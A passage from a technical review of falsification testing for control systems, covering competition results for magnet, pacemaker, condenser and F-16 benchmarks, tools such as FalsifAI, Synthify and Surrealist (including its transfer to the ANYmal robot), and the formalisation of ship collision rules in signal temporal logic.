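| Magnet, 0.04 | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| Pacemaker | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 10 (130) | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

On the F-16, four tools found a crash in every trial, after 46 to 389 simulations on average.

The results are much the same as for cars. Every tool in the table violated the easier magnet requirement, and so did random sampling, so the neural network did not make violations hard to find there. With the wider tolerance, Ψ-TaLiRo went from ten successes to none. ForeSee did well on the gearbox but never found a violation in the pacemaker, possibly because paces, like gears, are whole numbers, so the score moves in jumps. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate inputs, needed only about five simulations to find one. ATheNA's developers set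 it to favour low rates on this model, so violations probably consist of too few paces. The lowest permitted rate is an obvious guess for a language model given the input's name.

### Which models stayed unfalsified

No 2026 entrant found an input, in either format, that made the condenser violate its requirement. Part-X, which estimates the share of inputs that cause a violation, returned zero when entrants could choose the signal shape.

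Violations do exist, though. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that the tool FReaK found a violation in each of ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. Ramezani and colleagues' pulse generator had also found some. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so that year's zeros reflect which tools took part.

FReaK fits a surrogate that is linear in a set of transformed variables (a Koopman model) and computes which states this surrogate can reach. An exact optimiser then picks the reachable run with the lowest robustness score. FReaK checks that run's input on the real model and improves the surrogate if necessary, as ARIsTEO does. This approach may suit the condenser because the violating inputs seem to need particular timing. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each model to write their hints, and for the condenser they chose to maximise the swing in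 steam flow near the end of the run. Random values rarely produce a well-timed swing, but a surrogate of the dynamics can be used to find the timing that makes the pressure build up.

Part-X's upper bound of zero for the condenser was therefore not evidence of safety. Part-X also reported an upper bound of zero for the F-16 after finding no crash in ten trials, but four other tools found a crash in every trial, and FReaK had needed only one simulation to find one in 2025.

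The input format also affects the results for a third magnet requirement, which specifies how the magnet must rise and settle in the first three seconds. No 2026 entrant found a violation with free input signals, but random sampling found one in eight of ten trials when the signals consisted of three constant segments.

In both years, no tool found a violation in one non-car model, SB2. It is an artificial benchmark with one input and does not represent a physical machine. Its makers trained a recurrent network on traces that satisfy the formula, so there may be no violation to find.

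Even a proof that the condenser always met its requirement would cover very little, because the steam flow may deviate from 4 by only 0.25% and the formula excludes the first 30 seconds. Neither the tests nor such a proof would show what happens when the flow drops by 10%, which an operator would want to know.

### Learned and conventional controllers compared

Competition results are little help in judging whether learned controllers are harder to test than conventional ones, because each model comes with only one controller. Song, Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds directly in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022). They collected nine Simulink models from seven domains: three driving assistants, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each model came with a conventional controller, and the researchers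 trained replacements by reinforcement learning, trying several algorithms and reward functions.

They first ran 100 random inputs through each version. The conventional controllers did at least as well as the networks on hard safety limits in seven of the nine systems, all except the condenser and the water tank. Those two use PID control, which corrects according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's trend, and both briefly overshot the limit. The networks gave steadier commands and stayed within it. The networks did worse on the wind turbine and on automatic parking, where a controller has to balance several requirements or outputs. Training with a reward that combines many goals can produce a controller that meets one at the expense of the others.

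The study then tried falsification with four search algorithms from the tools Breach and S-TaLiRo. Each algorithm made 30 attempts per controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. On the reactor, each algorithm found violations of the safety limit in 28 to 30 attempts with the conventional controller and in none with any of three learned ones. On the condenser, the corresponding counts were 30 and 0. On the rocket, the learned controller was easier to falsify. A Nelder–Mead search found a failed landing in its first simulation in every attempt with the learned controller, but with the conventional one it succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts and needed about 81 simulations.

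Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. Finding no violations on the reactor and condenser doesn't establish this, because nobody knew whether those networks could violate the limit. The networks may have been better controllers within the permitted inputs.

The fuel-control results are better evidence of weak search, because violations certainly existed there. For one learned controller, Nelder–Mead found violations in all 30 attempts, an evolutionary search in 10, and the two S-TaLiRo algorithms in none. But for the conventional fuel controller, only the S-TaLiRo algorithms found any. So a team that tests a new machine with only one algorithm can miss violations that another would find easily, whether or not the controller is a neural network.

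The researchers also combined the learned and conventional controllers in three ways: picking one at random every 0.1 seconds or every second, averaging their outputs, and switching according to the situation, for instance to the controller that recovers faster when the error grows. They recommend switching by situation, which performed best in most cases. On the reactor, however, the search algorithms found violations of the safety limit with this combination in 1 to 11 of 30 attempts, and none with the learned controllers alone, because switching to the conventional controller brought back some of its failures. A Simplex arrangement would have the same flaw if its designers assumed the conventional controller was safer and never verified it.

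### Searching by neuron activity

The robustness score depends only on the system's outputs. If all the inputs near the current best score worse, the search can get stuck there, even though the network might behave quite differently on other inputs. In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues use the network's internal activity to decide where else to search.

Their starting point is neuron coverage, a measure from the testing of image classifiers. A neuron counts as covered once some test has pushed its output above a threshold, and tests that cover more neurons presumably exercise more of the network's behaviour. A controller runs over and over during one simulation, so the researchers extended the idea to eight criteria that take time into account. Some require a neuron to be active at one instant, and others require it to stay active for a given period. Others concern change. Under positive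 differential coverage, as Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines it, a neuron with output $n$ is covered if it rises by more than a threshold $h$ within an interval of length $d$:

$$n(t') - n(t) > h \quad \text{for some } t < t' \leq t + d$$

FalsifAI has two loops:

1. The outer loop generates input signals and keeps those that cover new neurons in a queue. A braking pattern that makes a previously quiet neuron jump goes into the queue even if its robustness score is unremarkable.
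2. The inner loop takes a signal from the queue and searches near it for a lower robustness score, as ordinary falsification does. If it finds no violation, the outer loop continues with the next signal.

The evaluation covered 18 networks and six requirements for three systems: adaptive cruise control, fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter. FalsifAI clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo. A more informative comparison was with a version that also spread out its tests, but across the input space and without using neuron activity. FalsifAI's results were usually close to this version's or better, though Zhang and colleagues say it did not always win. Much of its advantage over the older tools may therefore come from exploring more widely, and a smaller part from using neuron activity.

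Results for a later tool, Mosaic, fit this reading. Mosaic first looks for suspicious regions and then searches within them. The project page *rq3 falsification* compares it with three alternatives on 16 problems with learned controllers. Mosaic was best on nine and tied for best on four. On some of the others, a simplified version that explored at random did better.

FalsifAI also needs access to the network's internal activations. The company that built the controller has that access, but an outside tester with only an executable file does not.

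### Replacing the network with a short formula

Running the neural network can be the slowest part of a search for safety violations. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024, revised 2025), Shi, Yang and colleagues timed a conventional falsifier on a small simulated car that follows a road. Running the network took 409 of the search's 519 seconds, and simulating the car took 74.

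Their tool, Synthify, searches with a cheap imitation of the network. For the road-following car, the imitation is one line:

$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

where $\delta$ is the steering signal, $\eta$ the car's angle to the road and $d$ its distance from the centre line. In general, each output is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Synthify works as follows:

1. Begin with random coefficients and create 50 variants by adding random noise. For each noise pattern, use its mirror image as well.
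2. Run the system with each variant and measure how far its outputs are from the network's.
3. Shift the coefficients towards the variants that imitate the network best, and repeat until the match is close enough or the budget runs out.
4. Split the safety requirement into its parts. "The angle stays within 90 degrees and the distance below 2 metres" has four, because each quantity has an upper and a lower limit. Nine times out of ten, pick a part at random. Otherwise, pick the one with the lowest robustness score so far.
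5. Search for a violation of that part by simulated annealing, with the formula in place of the network.
6. Rerun any violation with the real network. If it disappears, adjust the coefficients on that input and continue.

ARIsTEO and FlexiFal approximate the whole system, including the plant. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a version of FlexiFal that trains a neural network to imitate the system and then attacks that network with tools made for fooling image classifiers. Synthify replaces only the controller, so its approximation errors are limited to the control commands.

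Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight systems with networks of 440 to 1,200 neurons. Four were road vehicles, and the others were a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, a quadcopter and an oscillator. They compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo (also written Ψ-TaLiRo), which used simulated annealing. The table shows the percentage of 50 attempts that found a violation, averaged over ten repetitions.

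| System | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 100 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0 | 100 |
| Oscillator | 99.0 | 100 |
| Road-following car | 96.2 | 100 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 100 |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0 | 100 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0 | 100 |

PSY-TaLiRo's average success rate is 54.5 percent, but few of the individual systems have a rate close to that. Among the systems other than road vehicles, Synthify's higher success rate comes almost entirely from the pendulum. On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds per violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Synthify also found violations of 84 percent of the separate parts of the requirements, compared with 35 percent for PSY-TaLiRo. A conventional search tends to find the same easy failure repeatedly, and engineers who fix it would learn nothing about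 the others.

When the researchers switched off the imitation, the success rate fell from 100 to 51.7 percent and the average time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. Speed can explain the change in time but not the change in success rate, since the number of attempts was fixed. A linear controller may give the search a smoother score to follow. It may also control the plant less well than the network, so the search reaches dangerous states sooner, and some of these are dangerous for the network too.

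Shi and colleagues took their test systems from a collection of 15, leaving out seven because earlier experiments had never produced a violation in them. This choice favoured success. The results show that Synthify finds failures quickly in controllers known to fail, but not how it performs when failures are very rare, as a manufacturer would hope they are shortly before release.

### How much the easy cases prove

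The formula language and the search programs moved from gearboxes to magnets, reactors and aircraft without modification. They also worked on learned controllers, and within a few years researchers had built tools that exploit the controller's network structure. An optimist could conclude that the car methods will work for almost any machine. Search may also extend to machines that take in far more data. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and Kavraki, 2024) presents a method for controllers whose sensor readings are high-dimensional and depend on the simulated surroundings. The method treats the controller as a black box and outperformed the alternatives in the paper's experiments, though these again used a car, which had to avoid obstacles.

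The models in this section are small. With the prescribed signals, a test consists of three numbers for the magnet, five for the pacemaker and 20 for the condenser. The F-16 model has three starting angles. Random sampling can do well in spaces this small, and it did on several requirements. The networks are also small. For most of these systems, researchers trained them specifically for the benchmark, and none has had the tuning a product would get.

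The models also omit much of what makes the real machines dangerous. The search can change the pacemaker's rate setting but not the patient's own heartbeat, although responding to that heartbeat is the device's main job. In the F-16 model, the ground is flat and at altitude zero. The quadcopter's controller receives two numbers, and its requirement limits two angles, so a collision would not count as a violation. None of the models includes a camera, a person who might step in the way, or a foot or gripper that touches something. Contact makes the search harder because forces jump when surfaces meet, so two nearly identical inputs can have very different outcomes. Surrogates and Gaussian processes work best when the score changes gradually.

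Synthify would run into two of these limits on a machine with a camera. Its formula needs one coefficient per input for every output, which is manageable for the 15 inputs of the eight-car platoon but not for the 1.8 million values in a modest colour image. Synthify would also save less time. On the road-following car, the network took 79 percent of the running time, so removing it could make the same search almost five times as fast. If drawing realistic images took 90 percent of the time, removing the network would save at most a tenth.

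## A drone testing tool moved to a four-legged inspection robot

Obstacle avoidance involves cameras and a cluttered space to cross, both of which those small models lacked. Surrealist is a search tool that researchers in Switzerland built to test obstacle avoidance in drones. In 2025 they moved it to ANYmal, ANYbotics' inspection robot, and reported what they kept, what they rewrote and how long the work took.

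### How Surrealist searches

The drones run PX4, an open-source flight-control program. An add-on called PX4-Avoidance detects obstacles with the onboard cameras and plans a path around them. The planner is conventional software with no neural network. A test consists of a mission (take off, fly to some waypoints, land) and a few boxes on the ground. The search sets the position, size and rotation of the boxes before take-off, and the boxes do not move during the flight.

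The score measures *clearance*, the distance between the drone and the obstacles. For a flight path with points $p$ and a set of obstacles $o$, the search minimises

$$\min_{p} \sum_{o} d(p,o) \;+\; 2\,\min_{p,\,o} d(p,o)$$

where $d$ is distance. The second term falls when the drone passes closer to any one box. The first is low when some point of the path is near all the boxes at once, so it favours layouts that send the drone between them.

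Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe the search, which works as follows:

1. Simulate a starting test, called the *seed*.
2. Pick one property of one box, such as its position from left to right. Simulate two variants, one with the property a step higher and one with it a step lower. For a change of position, the first step is 4 metres.
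3. If a variant scores better, keep it and continue in that direction, doubling the step after several successes in a row. If both variants score worse, halve the step. If neither changes the score, leave this property alone.
4. Do the same for every other property, then begin another round. Stop when a whole round brings no improvement or the budget of simulations runs out.

The researchers later called this search evolutionary, but it keeps one best test at a time instead of a population. The 2023 paper describes it as a greedy search chosen to save simulations.

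Surrealist runs its tests through a second program, Aerialist, described in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2024). A single text file lists the drone's settings, surroundings and commands. Aerialist starts PX4 and the Gazebo simulator from this file, flies the mission and collects the flight log. It can also run one test many times in parallel, because the drone may crash in one simulation and fly safely in the next, even with the same layout. The simulated drone's performance also depends on how much processing power is available, so Aerialist gives each run a fixed share. One experiment of 5,000 simulations took two days on a small cluster and would have taken about 20 days on a single machine.

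### Recorded flights and simulated crashes

Surrealist can use the same search to rebuild a real flight in simulation. It searches for obstacles that make the simulated drone fly the recorded path. Replaying the recorded commands doesn't work, because a second of full power gives the simulated drone a different speed from a real one with a slightly different weight, different motors and some wind.

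The researchers tried this with one real flight, across an empty car park with a cargo container in the way. They gave the search the flight log and a 3-metre cube in a guessed position, and it moved, resized and turned the cube to bring the simulated path closer to the recorded one. Over ten repetitions, the largest gap between the two paths shrank from 6.9 to 1.1 metres on average. Repeated simulations of the same set-up differed from each other almost as much as the rebuilt flights differed from the real one, so a much closer match would have meant little. The ten rebuilt obstacles also differed from each other, so the method finds surroundings that would explain the recorded flight, which may not be the real ones.

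For the failure search, the researchers simulated a flight past a box the size of a small building, then added a second box of the same size 15 metres to the side, where it did not affect the drone's path. The search could move only this second box, which ended up almost 8 metres closer to the first in the best layout. In the final layouts, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box in 84 percent of simulations and crashed in 25 percent. All ten repetitions of the search found a layout that caused crashes, after trying about 37 layouts on average.

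With the boxes slightly closer together than in that best layout, the drone always flew safely around the outside. The crashes came from a gap of in-between width, where the drone took different routes on different runs. A tester who tried only an obviously wide gap and an obviously narrow one would have seen no problem. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) follows this up by adding a term to Surrealist's score that measures how much the path varies between repeated simulations. It uses the tool to produce about 5,000 flight logs.

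All the crashes were simulated, and the search for them did not start from the rebuilt car-park flight. The experiment therefore tested the two halves of the tool separately. It doesn't show that the tool can start from a real flight log and find a failure that would also happen on a real drone.

### The drone-testing competitions

Since 2024, research teams have competed to generate difficult obstacle layouts for PX4-Avoidance, with Aerialist running the tests. Entrants place boxes that do not overlap inside an area of 70 by 40 metres. A test counts as *critical* if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box. Each run earns five points for a clearance below 0.25 metres, two for 0.25 to 1 metre and one for 1 to 1.5 metres. The score for a test is then

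$$\frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of boxes})^2 \times \text{flight time in minutes}}$$

so a layout with two boxes earns a quarter as much as one with a single box that produces the same clearance and flight time. This discourages entrants from simply filling the area with obstacles.

In 2026 each tool could run 100 simulations per mission and submit up to 20 tests for scoring. Half of the ranking depended on failures, a quarter on the variety of the layouts and a quarter on the variety of the flight paths. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the scores for three missions from the published files and added their own tool, which did not compete. The table shows how many of the scored tests were critical.

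| Tool | Mission 2 | Mission 4 | Mission 5 | Combined rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 20 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 19 of 20 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' tool | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 17 of 20 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 20 | 9.75 |

These rankings are not the official ones. *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), the organisers' record, covers four missions. Entrants chose between the conference ICST and the workshop SBFT, and each ranked its own entrants.

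Surrealist came last, finding many failures on one mission and none on another. In the same recalculation for 2025, it ranked well behind a tool that relies mostly on chance. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes that tool, which draws layouts at random from preset ranges and screens them on a simplified simulator. This simulator uses PX4's own planner and runs about ten times as fast as the full one. Surrealist was therefore a fairly weak searcher on drones, for which it was made, and a stronger tool might have found more failures in ANYmal.

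For their tool, Shrinah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict clearance on one straight mission, using 2,716 simulated layouts. To reuse it on any other mission, they pick one straight segment, rotate and shift it to match the training mission, and use the network to choose which layouts to simulate. About 42 percent of the competition's simulation budget yielded critical tests, compared with about 10 percent of the random layouts in the training data. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage because the two figures come from different missions and the budget doesn't include the training simulations.

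The predictions also got worse on the new missions. The typical error was 0.50 metres on the training mission, 0.71 on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, and 1.35 and 1.46 on missions that cross it two and three times. An error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the extra crossings, where the drone meets boxes that the network treats as already passed. The choice of tests probably adds to the error, because they measured only tests with a low predicted clearance, which are more likely to include predictions that were too low. Surrealist has no trained model that could become outdated. It relies only on new simulations of each mission, which makes it slow but easier to move to another machine.

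### What changed for ANYmal

Khatiri and colleagues kept the search algorithm and rebuilt most of what surrounds it.

| Part | Drones | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Search algorithm | One property at a time, with growing and shrinking steps | The same |
| Score | Clearance, plus a term for nearness to all boxes | Smallest clearance |
| What the search can change | Position, size and rotation of obstacles | The same, plus the robot's waypoints |
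| Shape of the machine | A point | A box |
| Result of a run | Smallest distance to an obstacle | Success, safety stop or timeout |
| Seeds | Rebuilt real flights or existing simulated tests | Tests designed by hand |
| Log files | PX4's format | The format of ROS, a widely used robot software framework |
| Simulator | Gazebo, controlled through PX4 | Gazebo with ANYbotics' robot model, controlled through a new interface |

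Treating a drone as a point does little harm when the distance threshold is 1.5 metres. But ANYmal has to fit through gaps not much wider than its body, so its length, width and heading determine whether it touches the sides. ANYbotics' engineers asked for the movable waypoints. A standard doorway has a fixed size, so resizing it would not make a useful test, but the robot may approach it from many angles and see it differently from each.

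The new code came to about 350 lines for Surrealist and 250 for Aerialist. The researchers also had to separate Aerialist's general parts from its PX4-specific ones and build an interface that translates test descriptions into commands for ANYmal's software. The whole job took three months, with the first author spending about 80 percent of his time on it and ANYbotics' engineers advising. ANYbotics already had a detailed simulation of the robot. A company without one would have to build it first, which would probably take far more work than adapting the search.

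The researchers left out half of the original tool, the part that rebuilds recorded runs. The failures they found on ANYmal therefore come from close variations of hand-made tests, with no link to a real run.

### Results for two navigation algorithms

In a pilot study, the researchers tested two experimental navigation algorithms, A and B, without access to their code. The robot had to walk 10 metres in a straight line past obstacles. The five seeds were two boxes side by side, two boxes offset from each other, two cylinders, a straight corridor and an L-shaped corridor. In the symmetric set-ups, the obstacles began 2 metres apart.

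Surrealist generated 429 tests while searching for failures in A. The researchers ran the same tests on B, then generated 422 new tests for B. The table below shows the percentages of successes, safety stops and timeouts. The timeout percentage is 100 minus the other two.

| Seed | A on A's tests | B on A's tests | B on B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes side by side | 39.2 / 40.5 / 20.3 | 81.1 / 5.4 / 13.5 | 72.5 / 12.2 / 15.3 |
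| Offset boxes | 42.1 / 44.9 / 13.0 | 69.2 / 0 / 30.8 | 89.8 / 8.3 / 1.9 |
| Cylinders | 75.0 / 23.2 / 1.8 | 98.3 / 1.8 / 0 | 76.3 / 22.0 / 1.7 |
| Straight corridor | 37.5 / 39.8 / 22.7 | 75.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 64.7 / 11.8 / 23.5 |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1 / 52.9 / 24.0 | 48.1 / 16.4 / 35.5 | 34.8 / 5.6 / 59.6 |
| All tests | 40.3 / 42.2 / 17.5 | 71.2 / 7.7 / 21.1 | 68.3 / 11.1 / 20.6 |

A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it kept going until the safety function stopped it, and sometimes it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

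Comparing B's 71.2 percent with A's 40.3 percent somewhat favors B, because the search had picked those tests to be hard for A. Judging each algorithm on the tests made for it is fairer, and B still leads by 28 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from fewer safety stops. B timed out slightly more often than A on the same tests, so it improved at passing obstacles but not at finding a way through.

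Khatiri and colleagues also take B's drop from 71.2 to 68.3 percent as a sign that Surrealist adapts to the weaknesses of each algorithm. With suites of this size, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. The rise in safety stops from 7.7 to 11.1 percent is somewhat better evidence but still not conclusive.

A larger gap in the study is the lack of a test suite with randomly placed obstacles. Without one, nobody can tell how many of these failures came from the search and how many came from simply running about 400 tests in tight spaces. This comparison matters because Surrealist was well behind a mostly random tool in the 2025 drone results.

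### Why clearance is a weak requirement

The clearance score is related to the robustness scores used for gearboxes. Let $d(t)$ be the distance from the robot's body to the nearest obstacle. The formula $G_{[0,T]}(d > c)$ requires the robot to stay more than $c$ from every obstacle until the time limit $T$, and its robustness score is the smallest clearance minus $c$. Minimising clearance is therefore the same as trying to falsify this formula.

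But ANYmal also has to arrive. With $g(t)$ as the distance to the goal and $\varepsilon$ as the permitted error, a fuller requirement is

$$G_{[0,T]}(d > c)\ \text{and}\ F_{[0,T]}(g < \varepsilon)$$

and by the usual rules its score is

$$\rho = \min\big(d_{\min} - c,\ \varepsilon - g_{\min}\big)$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 metres. In one layout, the robot passes a box with 0.2 metres of clearance and stops exactly on the goal. In another, it does not enter the gap, stays 0.8 metres from every obstacle and never gets within 4 metres of the goal. A search based only on clearance would select the first layout, since 0.2 is less than 0.8, even though the robot succeeded there. The fuller formula gives the first layout +0.2 and the second −3.7, so the second is correctly classed as the failure.

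The offset boxes probably show this effect. When Surrealist searched specifically for B's weaknesses, B's success rate on this seed rose from 69.2 to 89.8 percent. The new tests caused more safety stops, but timeouts fell from 30.8 to 1.9 percent. The search did not favor layouts where the robot timed out at a safe distance, although the researchers still counted any timeouts when they classified the finished runs by outcome.

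Clearance also does not account for speed. ANYmal's safety function halts the robot when its current velocity would carry it into an obstacle, so a distance that is fine at low speed may trigger a stop at walking pace. In one L-shaped corridor, A came within 0.03 metres of the corner and the safety function stopped it. B kept 0.1 metres away, which Khatiri and colleagues describe as a wide, clean turn. In the drone competitions, 0.1 metres would fall in the most dangerous category. The score transferred easily from the drone to the robot, but the distance that counts as dangerous had to be set again.

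ANYbotics' developers considered clearance a good enough proxy, because a robot that passes close to obstacles is more likely to hit one. Clearance is also convenient, because any simulator can supply the positions and shapes needed to calculate it, and nobody has to write down what the robot should do when a gap is too narrow or how long a detour may take. This transfer took only three months partly because it did not include writing requirements.

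### Six months at ANYbotics

After the pilot, ANYbotics' navigation team used the tool for six months. A senior engineer who had not taken part in the pilot led the work. The team generated tests to look for weaknesses in the navigation software it was shipping at the time, and ran the same tests on four candidates for the next version. The success rates, tests and failures are confidential, so the public evidence for this period is a survey of eight engineers.

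All eight participants rated the tool effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. They gave it an average of 4.6 out of 5 for comparing algorithms, and all eight said it was valuable for rerunning tests after a software change. They were less impressed by its efficiency, and half found it about as efficient as their existing methods, with automation as the main benefit. One engineer would not release a new navigation algorithm without running it through Surrealist, while another still wanted further trials on the physical robot.

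This is reasonable evidence that the tool was useful to the company, but it can't establish how many faults the tool found. Only three of the eight participants had used the tool. The other five knew it from presentations and discussions, and all eight watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. Two of the study's five authors work for ANYbotics, and the first author built the tool and supported the people using it. The study doesn't state whether any author answered the survey.

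One respondent reported that Surrealist had already shown every failure they had seen. Yet engineers found two new types of failure during field tests of the current software, and only then asked the first author to generate tests around them. Perhaps the respondent was counting those later tests. Turning a real failure into a seed still took manual work, and three of the eight respondents rated the effort as high. They wanted the tool to build seeds from the robot's recorded sensor data, much as the drone version already did with flight logs.

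The obstacles in the pilot were stationary boxes, cylinders and straight walls. One engineer pointed out that objects on industrial sites are rarely so uniform. The engineers also asked for sensor noise, moving obstacles, ramps and stairs. The pilot tested the walking controller only in easy conditions, on level ground. ANYbotics' locomotion team, which is responsible for that controller, has since begun work on a similar search.

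## Ships and the rules for preventing collisions at sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), the traffic code for ships, date from 1972 and also apply to remotely operated and autonomous ships. Engineers who test collision-avoidance software can therefore take their requirements from the code, but they have to supply most of the numbers themselves, because the drafters wrote for experienced sailors and left them to interpret terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "readily apparent".

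### One crossing encounter

Suppose two motor ships meet on the open sea in clear weather. One is heading north and the other west, both at 8 metres per second (about 16 knots). Each is 4 kilometres from the point where their paths cross, so if neither changes course or speed, they will collide there after 500 seconds.

From the northbound ship, the westbound ship stays in the same compass direction, ahead and to the right. Under Rule 7, a steady bearing to an approaching ship means that the crew must assume a risk of collision. Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on its right to keep clear, so the northbound ship must give way and should avoid passing in front. Under Rules 8 and 16, it must act early and make a change of course or speed large enough for the other crew to notice, rather than a series of small changes. The natural manoeuvre is a clear turn to the right that takes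 it behind the westbound ship.

The westbound ship is the *stand-on* ship. Under Rule 17 it keeps its course and speed, which makes it predictable. It may act once the northbound ship is clearly not giving way, and it must act once the northbound ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it does act, it should not normally turn left, towards the other ship. Rule 2 allows either ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

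### Choosing the thresholds

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote the rules for two ships in temporal logic. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, turned the give-way rules into STL with robustness scores. For a crossing, the formula has this form:

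$$G\big(\text{crossing lasts } t_p \rightarrow F_{[t_p,\,t_p+t_m]}(\text{turned right by } \delta)\ \text{and}\ F_{[t_p,\,t_p+2t_m]}(\text{not on collision course})\big)$$

The formula for "crossing" combines three conditions: the other ship is in a sector to the right, its heading points across the ship's path, and the two will come too close if neither changes course or speed. The formula needs at least five numbers that the COLREGs do not give.

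| Question | Threshold in Müller and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| How far ahead does a risk of collision count? | 420 seconds |
| How long must the situation last? | $t_p$ = 60 seconds |
| What is "ample time"? | $t_m$ = 75 seconds for the turn, twice that to get off the collision course |
| Which turn is "readily apparent"? | $\delta$ = 20 degrees |
| What is a safe distance? | 900 metres around each ship, so 1,800 metres between them |

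In the example, the formula does not apply for the first 80 seconds, because the collision is still more than 420 seconds away. The crossing must then last a minute, until second 140. The northbound ship has until second 215 to turn by 20 degrees and until second 290 to get off the collision course. If it did nothing, the distance between the ships would fall below 1,800 metres at about second 341.

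A 20-degree turn is readily apparent under this definition, but it does not resolve the encounter. Even if the northbound ship turned instantly at second 140, it would pass within about 700 metres of the other. Keeping 1,800 metres away would require a turn of about 52 degrees at second 140, or 68 degrees at second 215. Real ships also turn slowly. With the limits in Müller and colleagues' ship model, a 20-degree turn takes at least 53 seconds, or about 75 including the time to steady on the new course, which uses up all of $t_m$.

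The formula also omits Rule 8's instruction to avoid a series of small course changes. It compares the ship's heading with its heading when the encounter was detected, so four turns of 5 degrees would satisfy the 20-degree condition. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, count only the first change when a manoeuvre consists of several, which is closer to the rule.

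Müller and colleagues solve the scale problem seen in the gearbox benchmarks by converting every margin to seconds. They divide distances by the ship's top speed, angles by its fastest turning rate and speed differences by its greatest acceleration. The margins then roughly measure how soon the condition could change.

Waves and imperfect sensors make it hard to tell which type of encounter two ships are in. A two-degree difference in the other ship's bearing, from 9 to 11 degrees off the bow, can make the encounter a crossing, in which one ship holds its course, instead of a head-on encounter, in which both turn right. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, built a runtime monitor that allows for this uncertainty. It uses a set of states that the other ship will probably reach in the next few seconds, rather than one predicted path, and computes the lowest and highest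 robustness score over that set. If both scores are positive, the encounter is present for every state in the set; if only one is positive, the result is inconclusive. In tests in waves with model ships 1 and 2.6 metres long, the monitor detected risk more reliably than ordinary STL and a common risk measure.

### When the stand-on ship must act

Rule 17 is hard to formalise because the same turn is forbidden early in an encounter, optional later and compulsory at the end, and the timing of these changes depends on what the other ship fails to do.

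Pedersen and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, draw rings around the stand-on ship. The rings mark where the other ship would be 7, 5 and 2 minutes before the closest approach if both stayed on a collision course. While the other ship is outside the seven-minute ring, the stand-on ship must hold its course and speed. Once the other ship is inside that ring, the stand-on ship may manoeuvre, and once the other ship is inside the five-minute ring, it must. The other ship should never get inside the two-minute ring. When a ship approaches slowly from behind, these times correspond to very short distances, so the researchers add circles of a fixed minimum size. They offer the times as examples, to be adjusted to the ship and the location.

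These rings and the give-way thresholds cannot be chosen separately. In the example, the northbound ship crosses the seven-minute ring at second 80, exactly when the give-way formula first detects the encounter. It crosses the five-minute ring at second 200, so the westbound ship must act. But the northbound ship still has 15 seconds to complete its 20-degree turn and 90 seconds to get off the collision course. Both ships could therefore obey their own formulas and still manoeuvre at the same time, although the rules divide the duties so that one ship stays predictable.

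Pedersen and colleagues' STL formula for Rule 17 also leaves out the five-minute ring. It penalises a stand-on ship for manoeuvring too early and for letting the other ship cross the two-minute ring. A stand-on ship that waits to manoeuvre until just before the other ship reaches the two-minute ring gets no penalty for being late.

*Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Hake, Austel and colleagues, 2025) uses distances and a sequence of phases. In its example, a faster ship is overtaking a 40-metre ship that is travelling at 5 knots. The slower ship must hold its speed to within half a knot until the other is between 500 and 400 metres away. It may then speed up and turn right, and must be at least 100 metres from the other's projected path before the ships are 200 metres apart. At a closing speed of 5 knots, the faster ship would close a 400-metre gap in about two and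 a half minutes, far less than the seven minutes in Pedersen and colleagues' example. A small ship can wait longer before acting, so no single threshold will suit every ship.

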